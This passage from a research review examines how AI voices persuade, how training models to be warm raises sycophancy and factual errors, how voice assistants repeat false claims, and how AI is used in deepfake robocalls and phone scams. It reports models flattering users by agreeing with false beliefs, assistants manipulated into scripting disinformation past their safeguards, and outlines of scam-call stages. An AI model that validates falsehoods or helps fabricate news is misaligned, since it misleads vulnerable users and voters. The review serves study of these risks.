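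Fan and Liu propose softer wording, such as "AI-assisted", to inform people without making them reflexively sceptical. This might be reasonable for a helpline that gives good advice, but it would also suit a company that wants to meet a disclosure rule while losing as little influence as possible. A listener could easily think "AI-assisted" means that a human is speaking with some help from software. In addition, an experimenter told their participants about the label just before they heard four short clips. A person who calls a comforting assistant might instead hear "I'm an AI" once, in the same gentle voice it uses for everything else, and then talk to it for half an hour.

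## Whether talking with an AI changes people's minds

A tone of voice can influence which product someone chooses on a shopping page. A conversation gives an AI more ways to persuade, because it can ask what the listener thinks, answer objections and try another argument when the first one fails. Researchers have tested such conversations on thousands of people. Most of the conversations were about politics, where researchers can easily ask for people's opinions before and after.

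Talking with an AI changes some people's minds. Factual claims, true or not, seem to cause most of the change, which mostly fades within months. It is much less clear whether the same arguments persuade people more when they hear them than when they read them. An experiment could test this by having one AI make the same case to everyone, in writing to half of them and by voice to the rest, but the largest experiments used only text or only speech, or measured the two in different ways.

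### Spoken conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, describes an early test on more than 3,800 people, all in American states with safe Senate races. Some listened to an audio clip and others had a spoken conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI measured how far participants' hypothetical party preferences moved.

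The humans changed opinions more than the AI did. The AI's clips had 78 per cent of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of the human conversations. When OpenAI measured again a week later, the effect was close to zero for both the AI conversations (0.8 per cent) and the AI clips (−0.72 per cent).

OpenAI's persuasion ratings for GPT-4o don't show whether speech or text persuades better. OpenAI rated the model's voice as low risk and its written output as just above the threshold for medium risk, but the two tests covered different topics. The written test also compared GPT-4o with articles by professional writers, and GPT-4o was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. The model is more than two years old, and newer ones are considerably more persuasive.

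In the largest spoken experiment, *The Sound of Persuasion* from Brigham Young University, 4,300 people talked by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. Each agent was randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Researchers who study human speakers struggle to separate the effect of the voice from that of the argument, because men and women often argue differently. This experiment largely avoided that problem by giving every agent the same prompt, though the exact words still varied from call to call.

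On average, the gender of the voice made no difference. But female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, while male-sounding voices were not. The effect of warmth might also depend on the message, so that a gentle voice strengthens an argument for more hospital funding but weakens one for longer prison sentences. The experiment didn't test this, because it varied only the gender of the voice.

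A spoken AI can also shift opinions without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), about 600 people were either in a control group or talked with one of three versions of an AI. One version took the position "too far", another "not far enough", and the third had no instruction to persuade. All three moved opinions relative to the control group. The third version had more effect on people who initially disagreed with it, so it was not just agreeing with everyone. A company with no political aims could still influence its users' politics.

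*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked people for their opinion after every message instead of only at the start and end. In the audio group, 24 people heard four replies from GPT-5 on questions such as whether social media makes people stupid. GPT-5's instructions limited each reply to 300 characters or about 30 seconds and allowed it to lie. This group changed their minds significantly more than a control group of nine people who discussed something else.

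The written version worked too, but Moore and colleagues did not test it against the audio version. They recruited some groups at different times, and with 24 people in the audio group and 32 in the matching text group, only a large difference would have shown up. The audio group could also read the arguments in an on-screen transcript.

### Typed arguments against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated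 to politics.

The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of humans.

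People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Each person had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was a little more than three times as large. Payments are better evidence about fraud risk than ratings, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than handing over one's savings.

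Most of these effects did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Fading matters less to a fraudster than to a political campaign that starts months before the vote, because the fraudster's victim only has to stay convinced until the transfer goes through.

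### Why facts seem to matter

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the AI's lead, and tested the idea from both sides.

The researchers first tried to improve the human debaters' performance. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The researchers also created a restricted AI, limited to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

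| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Shift in opinion, compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The coached debaters and the restricted AI were about equally persuasive. The restriction had cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75 per cent, so a false claim may help persuade about as much as a true one.

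The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have compensated in some other way, perhaps with better-chosen claims or more rapport. The restriction also made the AI's messages both shorter and slower, so the result doesn't show which change made it less persuasive.

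*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of an AI that argues people out of conspiracy theories, better separates the effect of facts from that of length. When researchers told the AI to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, its output dropped from 1,226 words per conversation to 588. Belief in the theory still fell by 13.8 points, with no detectable loss of effect. When they removed the facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

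It is less certain whether people need to be able to answer back to be persuaded. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that interacting with an AI persuaded people little more than a single generic message did. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies whose results depended partly on whether the AI held a conversation or wrote one message. If one message does nearly as well, a recorded voicemail could pose much of the risk of a live call and cost far less.

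### How much fits into a phone call

Speech puts a limit on how much information an AI can supply. At about 150 words a minute, a reasonable speed for conversation, a six-minute call has room for

6 × 150 = 900 words

from both sides together. If they share the time equally, the AI gets 450. The table shows how long a call would have to be, with equal shares, for the AI to say everything it wrote in the typed experiments. The word counts for Hackenburg and colleagues multiply the average message by the average number of turns, so they are approximate.

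| Typed conversation | AI's words | Factual claims | Length of an equivalent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, unrestricted AI | 1,900 | 37 | 25 minutes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, restricted AI | 350 | 12 | 5 minutes |
| *Just the Facts*, usual length | 1,226 | 26 | 16 minutes |
| *Just the Facts*, brief version | 588 | 18 | 8 minutes |

An AI on a six-minute call is therefore closest to the restricted AI. Its 450 words would hold 9 to 15 claims, depending on how densely it makes them. If claims persuade as well in speech as in text, an AI on a short call should lose much of its advantage over the debaters.

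Human debaters would also be faster if they spoke. The 54 words that took a debater 95 seconds to compose and type take about 22 seconds to say. Someone who types slowly may speak fluently, and fundraisers and salespeople have years of practice at it. This would fit OpenAI's finding that human speakers were more persuasive than GPT-4o, although the model's age explains that result just as well.

A phone call is still not safe, because even the restricted AI moved opinions by almost 10 points compared with the control group, about as far as world-class debaters did after coaching. An AI also doesn't have to search its memory for a statistic, so it could still fit more claims into a minute than most human callers. The brief version in *Just the Facts* would take only eight minutes by phone. A companion app that someone talks to for half an hour in the evening has time to say everything the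 unrestricted AI wrote.

A reader can skim a long message or reread a doubtful sentence, but a listener has to take in claims at the speed of the voice. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. A call might leave even less, because the next sentence begins before the listener has time to question the last one. It might also make the claims less persuasive, because listeners forget many of them.

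### Facts or warmth

Two studies from 2025 support the view that information matters more than charm. In the first, published in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans exchanged messages with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* attributes such results to "flooding voters with real and fabricated facts".

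The second study, in *Science*, was earlier work by Hackenburg and several colleagues. Additional training raised the persuasiveness of AI models by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that worked did so by making the models supply more information, and they also made the models less accurate. These results count somewhat against the idea that a supportive assistant is dangerous mainly because it knows its listener well, at least when it comes to choosing arguments.

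The 2026 experiments give more direct evidence on warm techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values, or open questions and attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and some may have turned to stories because the other person had already dismissed their facts.

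When the researchers restricted the length and speed of the AI's replies, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7. Long, detailed answers may themselves come across as attentive. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more emotionally stirring than the canvassers, even though its instructions told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who had just been persuaded may have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

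Moore and colleagues had a language model score each message for logic, emotion and attempts to sound credible. In the standard text group, emotional appeals had no clear connection with how much people changed their views, and attempts to sound credible were associated with less persuasion. A set of 750 older debates gave the same result. But in another group of 84, which discussed a single topic, 44 people barely changed their views, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then partly reverted. Those 40 had typically received more emotional messages. Emotional appeals may therefore work quickly on some people and then wear off, but the AI may equally have become more emotional with people who were already responding.

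All of these studies tested warm wording, not a warm tone of voice. The finding that facts persuade better than stories in typed political debate therefore doesn't show how a soothing voice affects a frightened person. It does suggest that an operator who wanted to change opinions would have more success by giving the soothing voice plenty of facts to present.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

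People who join a persuasion study agree to sit through an argument, but in everyday use they can close the app or change the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

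The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

The effect was small, probably because few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. An assistant that comforts people every night about loneliness or debt would have many more chances to influence their views on those subjects, and a company could have it bring them up. A cold caller can raise their chosen subject immediately. Being open about the aim doesn't seem to hinder persuasion much, since in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably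 weaken its effect.

Tadepalli goes further, arguing that if AI were as persuasive as the experiments imply, its effects should be visible by now, since campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models as researchers. He finds no evidence of such effects. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but it is weaker against concerns about fraud or commercial pressure, where a scheme can fail with almost everyone and still make a profit.

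Reach may matter more than skill. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is. A mediocre caller that shifts opinions by 2 points in each of 10,000 conversations produces four times as much total change as an excellent one that shifts them by 10 points in each of 500. That difference would come from cheap automation, regardless of how the voice sounded.

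### What the voice itself might add

Hackenburg and colleagues expect rapport and empathy to matter more in speech or face to face than in typing, which might help or hurt human persuaders. The research they cite gives little reason to expect a large effect. One study of political messages found video only slightly more persuasive than text. Another found that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. The second study is probably the closest comparison to an emotionally supportive assistant, since much of what such an assistant does is listen without judging. But the listeners in the study were human and were trying to persuade, whereas someone who calls a helpline at night wants the listening for its own sake.

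Smaller studies of spoken AI seldom include a written version. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), for example, 24 people argued aloud with a chatbot about views they held firmly, for six to eight minutes per topic. All of them spoke rather than typed, so the experiment cannot show whether typing would have led to different results. The earlier comparison of spoken and written permission requests involved a single question and no argument.

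A better experiment would have the same AI give the same arguments to at least three groups, one in text, one in a flat voice and one in a warm voice. Each group would have to receive the same number of words, because otherwise the text group would get more facts. Detecting a gap of 2 or 3 points would take thousands of people. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether a warm voice would strengthen the effect of the arguments, weaken it or make no difference.

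## How comforting voices can spread false claims

A comforting assistant can spread false claims without anyone intending it, because training a model to be warm can make it less willing to correct people. Someone can also deliberately use a synthetic voice to spread a falsehood. Researchers have documented the accidental spread of false claims well in text but have barely tested it in speech. The deliberate falsehoods reported from recent American elections reached voters through recordings and advertisements, not through conversations with a supportive voice assistant.

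### Warm models make more mistakes

The main evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to be warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language. They instructed it to keep the facts the same. They then fine-tuned each of five language models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

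Both versions answered trivia questions, medical questions, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The warm models made more errors on all four sets. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, with an average of 7.4. That is a lot, given that the original models were wrong only 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the set. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four sets.)

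The researchers then added remarks to the questions, in which the user expressed a feeling, admired the model or stated a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
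| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness was the only emotion that significantly widened the gap in errors. In 1,000 questions from sad users, the warm models would give about 119 more wrong answers than the originals, compared with 74 more in 1,000 plain questions. In the paper's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

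An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes a milder example. When a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama-70b welcomed the question, replied that many products sometimes do, and suggested checking the labels. A falsehood this mild, mixed with sensible advice, is much harder to notice than the claim that the Earth is flat.

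Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap in error rates from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

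The warm models scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. Qwen-32b still lost up to 14 points when users stated a wrong belief. This matters because operators often use system prompts to set a voice assistant's personality.

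Ibrahim and colleagues don't know why warmth has this effect. The models may have learned it from human writing, in which kind people soften hard truths, or from human raters who rewarded kindness over accuracy. The researchers also caution that real users may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. People who turn to a comforting assistant at night probably do this more often than most. The study didn't test anxiety, though, which the woman with the two prescriptions would be more likely to feel.

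At least one commercial model has had a related problem. *The AI's Poker Face* recounts that in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it described as "noticeably more sycophantic". The update tended to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger.

### The same problem in speech

Ibrahim and colleagues changed the wording of replies and tested them in text, so their results do not show whether a soft voice has the same effect. Sympatheia speaks its replies, but Dindar and colleagues did not test whether its empathetic replies were accurate.

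Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, tested sycophancy in models that accept audio. They asked multiple-choice questions and then put pressure on the model, for example by rejecting its answer, asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong option. Their main measure was

share misled = (correct first answers that the model changed) ÷ (all correct first answers)

On arithmetic and moral questions, the models changed 14 per cent of their correct answers when both the question and the pressure were written, about 18.5 per cent when one of the two was spoken, and 41.5 per cent when both were. Much of that last average comes from Qwen2-Audio, an open model that went from 35 per cent when both were written to 80 per cent when both were spoken. The steadier models also changed correct answers about six times as often, with Gemini 2.5 Flash rising from 3.6 to 20.5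 per cent and the GPT-4o mini models from 3.8 to 23.9 per cent.

When the models' first answer was wrong, the same kinds of pressure led them to the right one in 23 per cent of cases in speech, compared with 31 per cent in writing, so they were not simply more open to correction in speech. Yao and colleagues suspect that the models retain a spoken question less reliably and give a spoken objection more weight. Over-agreement tended weakly to be lower when the user spoke more slowly, and background noise had no consistent effect.

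None of these tests involved warmth or emotional support, and the models only had to pick an option. A warm voice assistant might combine the two effects, but neither study tested one.

*The AI's Poker Face* examined longer spoken conversations in which people discussed with GPT-4o whether feminism has gone too far. A second AI model read the transcripts and judged whether GPT-4o had reinforced the user's opinion without really challenging it. It found this sycophancy in 98 per cent of conversations when GPT-4o had no assigned position, and in 87 per cent when it had one.

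Sycophancy had no detectable link with how much people's opinions changed, but people who received it felt that the AI agreed with them more, felt better about the conversation and rated the AI as more persuasive. Only about one conversation in eleven lacked sycophancy, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.

### What a listener cannot check

False claims, whether accidental or deliberate, are usually easier to catch in writing than in speech. A written answer can link each statement to its source, so a reader can open the page, see that it is seven years old or belongs to a company that sells supplements, and go back to the sentence that relied on it.

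At 150 words a minute, naming three sources in ten words each would add 12 seconds to a spoken answer. That is a long wait for someone who only asked whether two pills are safe together, so designers will be tempted to leave the sources out. A synthetic voice can also deliver a quotation, a summary and a guess with the same fluency. Links on an app's screen don't help someone who is driving or lying in the dark with the phone on the pillow.

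People may also feel rude asking a kind voice where it got its information. This reasoning is plausible, but not all the experiments support it. In Zhang and colleagues' question-answering tasks, a friendly voice lowered people's trust in factual information. A study of vaccine misinformation produced an even more surprising result.

### When a similar personality provoked resistance

In *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023), researchers at Penn State University and the New Jersey Institute of Technology had 401 people listen to a voice assistant that gave false information about COVID-19. Participants first answered questions about how extroverted they were and whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. They then asked the assistant questions such as "Who should NOT get the COVID-19 vaccine?" and heard audio clips in reply.

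The assistant sounded either introverted or extroverted, with the extroverted voice being higher, faster and louder. One group received a voice at random, and another chose from five. A third group also received a random voice but believed that the researchers had matched it to their personality. The researchers could then compare people whose assistant happened to resemble them with people whose assistant did not.

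Of the 108 unvaccinated participants, 41 said afterwards that they would get the vaccine, and 25 of those 41 had heard an assistant with a personality similar to their own. The researchers had instead expected people to believe more misinformation from such an assistant. According to NJIT, half of the unvaccinated people with a matching assistant changed their minds. If these are the same 25 people, about 50 had a match, and 16 of the other 58 or so (about 28 per cent) changed their minds.

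S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks people process a message more carefully when the voice resembles them, and so notice that it is trying to persuade them. This conflicts with Hyun's results, but she matched timbre and tested product recommendations, while this experiment matched personality and used a subject most people already had firm views on.

Sundar advises replicating the study before anyone applies it, which seems right for a surprising result from 108 people. All three groups heard misinformation, so the study can't show how many people would have changed their minds after accurate answers. It also recorded only what participants said they intended to do. The experiment doesn't show that comforting voices make people sceptical, because a high, fast, loud voice is close to the opposite of a comforting one.

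### Whether voice products repeat false news

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested three commercial voice assistants, ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+, on 20 false claims, five each about health, American politics, world news and foreign disinformation (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *Risky AI*). The testers presented each claim in three ways: they asked neutrally whether it was true, asked a leading question as if it were true, and requested a script that presented it as fact. Some of these malicious script requests included instructions for getting around the safeguards.

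The table shows how many claims each assistant repeated. The neutral figures are converted from the 5 per cent rates in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, and the leading figures are calculated by subtraction.

| Type of prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
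| Malicious | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 13 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The neutral row matters most for someone who only wants to know whether a story is true. One error in 20 is too little data to establish a rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. The audit also didn't include a distressed user, and sadness widened the gap most in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

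The assistants handled health claims better than foreign disinformation. Across all prompts, ChatGPT repeated 5 of 15 foreign disinformation items and Gemini repeated 6, but ChatGPT repeated no health claims and Gemini repeated one. When the auditors requested a radio segment on the dangers of the hepatitis B vaccine, ChatGPT debunked the claim instead. But both assistants produced a segment about the children of Ukrainian oligarchs dying in a fire at a Swiss ski resort, when there were no known Ukrainians among the victims.

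Amazon pointed to its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. Blachez and colleagues conclude that access to accurate news can stop an assistant from spreading falsehoods. That may be true, but three products are too few to show it, especially since the companies don't disclose how their systems work. The audit included no true claims, so it cannot rule out that Alexa+ refuses too readily.

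It is also unclear whether voice products repeat false claims more often than written ones. NewsGuard (2025) audited ten text chatbots and found that they repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time, more than either ChatGPT or Gemini did by voice. But that audit was earlier and covered a different set of products, so the comparison doesn't show that speech is safer.

The malicious prompts measured a different danger from the other two. A user who gives one already knows the claim is false and wants a realistic clip to share.

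### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-documented election case happened on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received a robocall (an automated call that plays a recording) that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and used his catchphrase "malarkey". It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting in November.

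The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications in the United States, describes how the scheme worked. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and sent it to a street magician, who produced the audio with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. Kramer then gave a calling company the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters, and the company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. The fake voice cost about 1.6 cents per call, not counting the cost of placing the calls.

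Kramer also falsified the caller ID to show the number of a former state party chair who was treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name. He told investigators that New Hampshire residents are more likely to answer a call from their own state.

The robocall impersonating Biden relied on his identity, a misleading message, a local number and cheap automation, and had little to do with comfort. It didn't respond to the listener's mood, and the only reply it allowed for was a request to be removed from the list. The FCC's order doesn't estimate how many people stayed home because of the call.

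The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. According to WBUR (2024), it initially sought $2 million from Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, before the company agreed to a settlement. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that a jury later acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he admitted organising the calls. In a separate civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters, a federal court ruled against him by default because he never appeared.

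### AI in the 2026 midterms

By the 2026 midterms, AI-generated material had become an ordinary part of American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political ads up to 11 October, with $137 million spent on them, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes attack ads that feature defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Dale Leal (2026) writes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule covers the use of AI in political advertising and that its effect on voters is still unknown.

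*Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning that scammers were using cloned voices to imitate candidates and steal money and voters' personal data. Their methods included fake political action committees (groups that raise money for campaigns) and fake voter registration pages. Although these scammers were not seeking votes, they exploited the same trust in a familiar voice as the New Hampshire robocall.

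In August 2026, the conservative political group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let it call mobile phones with AI voices without prior consent. The agency had ruled in 2024 that such calls require it. An FCC spokesperson said there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

An assistant could also mislead voters by accident. *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, warned voters about fabricated audio and video, and also about ordinary chatbots, which can give the wrong polling place, deadline or voting requirements. A kind voice could make an error such as a wrong polling place worse, because a worried first-time voter may be relieved to get an answer and not look any further.

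### Recordings and conversations

The robocall and the advertisements broadcast the same message to everyone, whereas an interactive assistant could fit the false claim to each voter's worries. The election cases above show fake audio being broadcast, but none shows an interactive, supportive voice spreading a deliberate falsehood. Supportive voices are already in everyday use, so they can spread false claims by accident without new technology or a malicious operator.

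It would not be difficult to set up a voice assistant to spread false claims deliberately. In *The AI's Poker Face*, GPT-4o argued aloud for a position after a short instruction to maintain it, even without an instruction to persuade. It argued less directly when its position was that feminism has gone too far, changing the subject to avoid an argument in 55 per cent of those conversations, compared with 21 to 27 per cent of the others. When people disagreed with that position, GPT-4o engaged with their stated reasons only a quarter of the time.

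Listeners nevertheless rated GPT-4o as about equally persuasive whichever position it took. But compared with the control group, the evasive version shifted their opinions by only 0.38 points on an 11-point scale, while the version that argued that feminism has not gone far enough shifted them by 0.96. An agreeable manner can apparently hide a weak argument from listeners without making up for its weakness. However, the topic was a matter of opinion, and listeners may find less to object to when an assistant misstates a simple fact.

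The lack of election cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a conversation leaves fewer traces than a broadcast. In New Hampshire, news outlets could report on one recording that thousands of people had received, and investigators traced the calls through three companies to Kramer. An interactive assistant would talk to each person privately and say something slightly different each time. To expose it, a journalist would probably need several people to share recordings of their conversations.

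## How AI is used in phone fraud

Criminals already rent software that can talk to victims on the phone. In the experiments so far, the best AI callers were about as persuasive as human ones, so their main effect is to make calls cheaper. Unlike a human fraudster, software can hold dozens of conversations at once. Nobody has yet shown that a comforting voice makes these calls more successful.

### The stages of a scam call

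Most scam calls follow the same steps, whether the caller is a person or a machine. The caller gives a reason for calling, alarms or reassures the listener, asks for something and answers any doubts. The earlier example of the retired teacher and her bank's "care team" shows what AI changes at each step.

The pretext for the call might be a suspicious payment. AI adds little at this stage, because fraudsters have long been able to fake the number that appears on the victim's screen. *Users really do answer telephone scams* describes ten phone-phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the study. A faked caller ID significantly affected whether people revealed their Social Security number. Software does make it easier to greet each person by name and mention the right bank.

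The caller then tells the victim that somebody is emptying her account, but that she has done nothing wrong and there is still time to stop it. The alarm makes her want help, and the reassurance makes the caller seem like the right person to provide it. A human caller may sound bored or nervous by the fortieth call of the day, while a synthetic voice still sounds as patient as it did at the start.

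Fraudsters who use AI still ask people to read out a code, give a password or move money. Software can be clumsier than a person at making these requests. In a Portuguese experiment with live calls, the AI caller often interrupted people who were spelling out a password, and then had to ask for it again.

AI changes phone fraud most when the victim asks a question, such as why her bank needs a code. A recording cannot answer, so older automated scams put a person on the line. In a "press 1" scam, a recorded message warns of fraud and tells the victim to press 1 for help, which connects her to a criminal. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes a partly automated service called p1bot, which costs $399 a month. Its operators listen to the victim and respond with clips they have generated in an AI voice, so they don't have to speak. If a language model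 composes the answers, the operators don't have to listen to the call either.

### What 4,100 listeners said they would do

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on automated scam calls. They recruited 4,100 people, representative of American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned them to 37 versions of a call. Each person heard a recording or read a transcript, rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would comply. The AI voices came from six systems: Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Human speakers provided a baseline. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, which makes Llama, so their employer had an interest in how the systems compared.

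Overall, 16.5 per cent of people said they would comply with the AI caller or were unsure. Including the unsure is reasonable because a hesitant person may give in, but the share who said they would comply must have been smaller.

The answers depended heavily on the scenario. The table compares the odds of complying, meaning the number of people who would or might comply divided by the number who would not.

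| Scenario | Odds of complying, relative to the Mastercard call |
|---|---|
| Problem with a Mastercard account | 1 |
| Problem with a Gmail account | No significant difference |
| Request for a donation | About 3 |
| "Police-Grandma" | 3.1 |
| Sister in distress, with a cloned voice | 5.33 |

Comparing odds makes the differences look larger than they are. In the sister scenario, 36.1 per cent of people would or might comply, so the odds were 0.361 ÷ 0.639 = 0.565. Dividing by the odds ratio of 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for the Mastercard call, or a compliance rate of about 10 per cent. The rate in the sister scenario would therefore have been nearly four times as high.

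The comparison between the Mastercard, Gmail and donation calls is the fairest because all three used the same five AI voices. Changing the story and the request roughly tripled the odds, which suggests that the words matter a lot. This doesn't rule out an effect of tone, since a system may read an appeal for charity more warmly than a message about a credit card. People may also see less risk in donating than in giving a stranger their account details.

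Ratings of the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than ratings of how human it sounded, whether people thought they were hearing a human or an AI. A fraudster therefore doesn't need a perfect imitation of a human voice. But the same person rated the caller and said whether they would comply, and someone inclined to say yes will tend to describe the caller as persuasive. The survey of soap reviews by Pias and colleagues had a similar problem. The persuasiveness rating also covers both what the caller said and how it sounded, so the result does not show whether warmth helped.

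The content of a call also affected people's wariness more than the voice did. People rated callers worse on all four scales (sentiment, persuasiveness, trustworthiness and human-likeness) when the call was a scam attempt than when it was neutral, whether they heard a recording or read a transcript. In the neutral recordings, Sesame and a cloned ElevenLabs voice sounded about as human as a real person.

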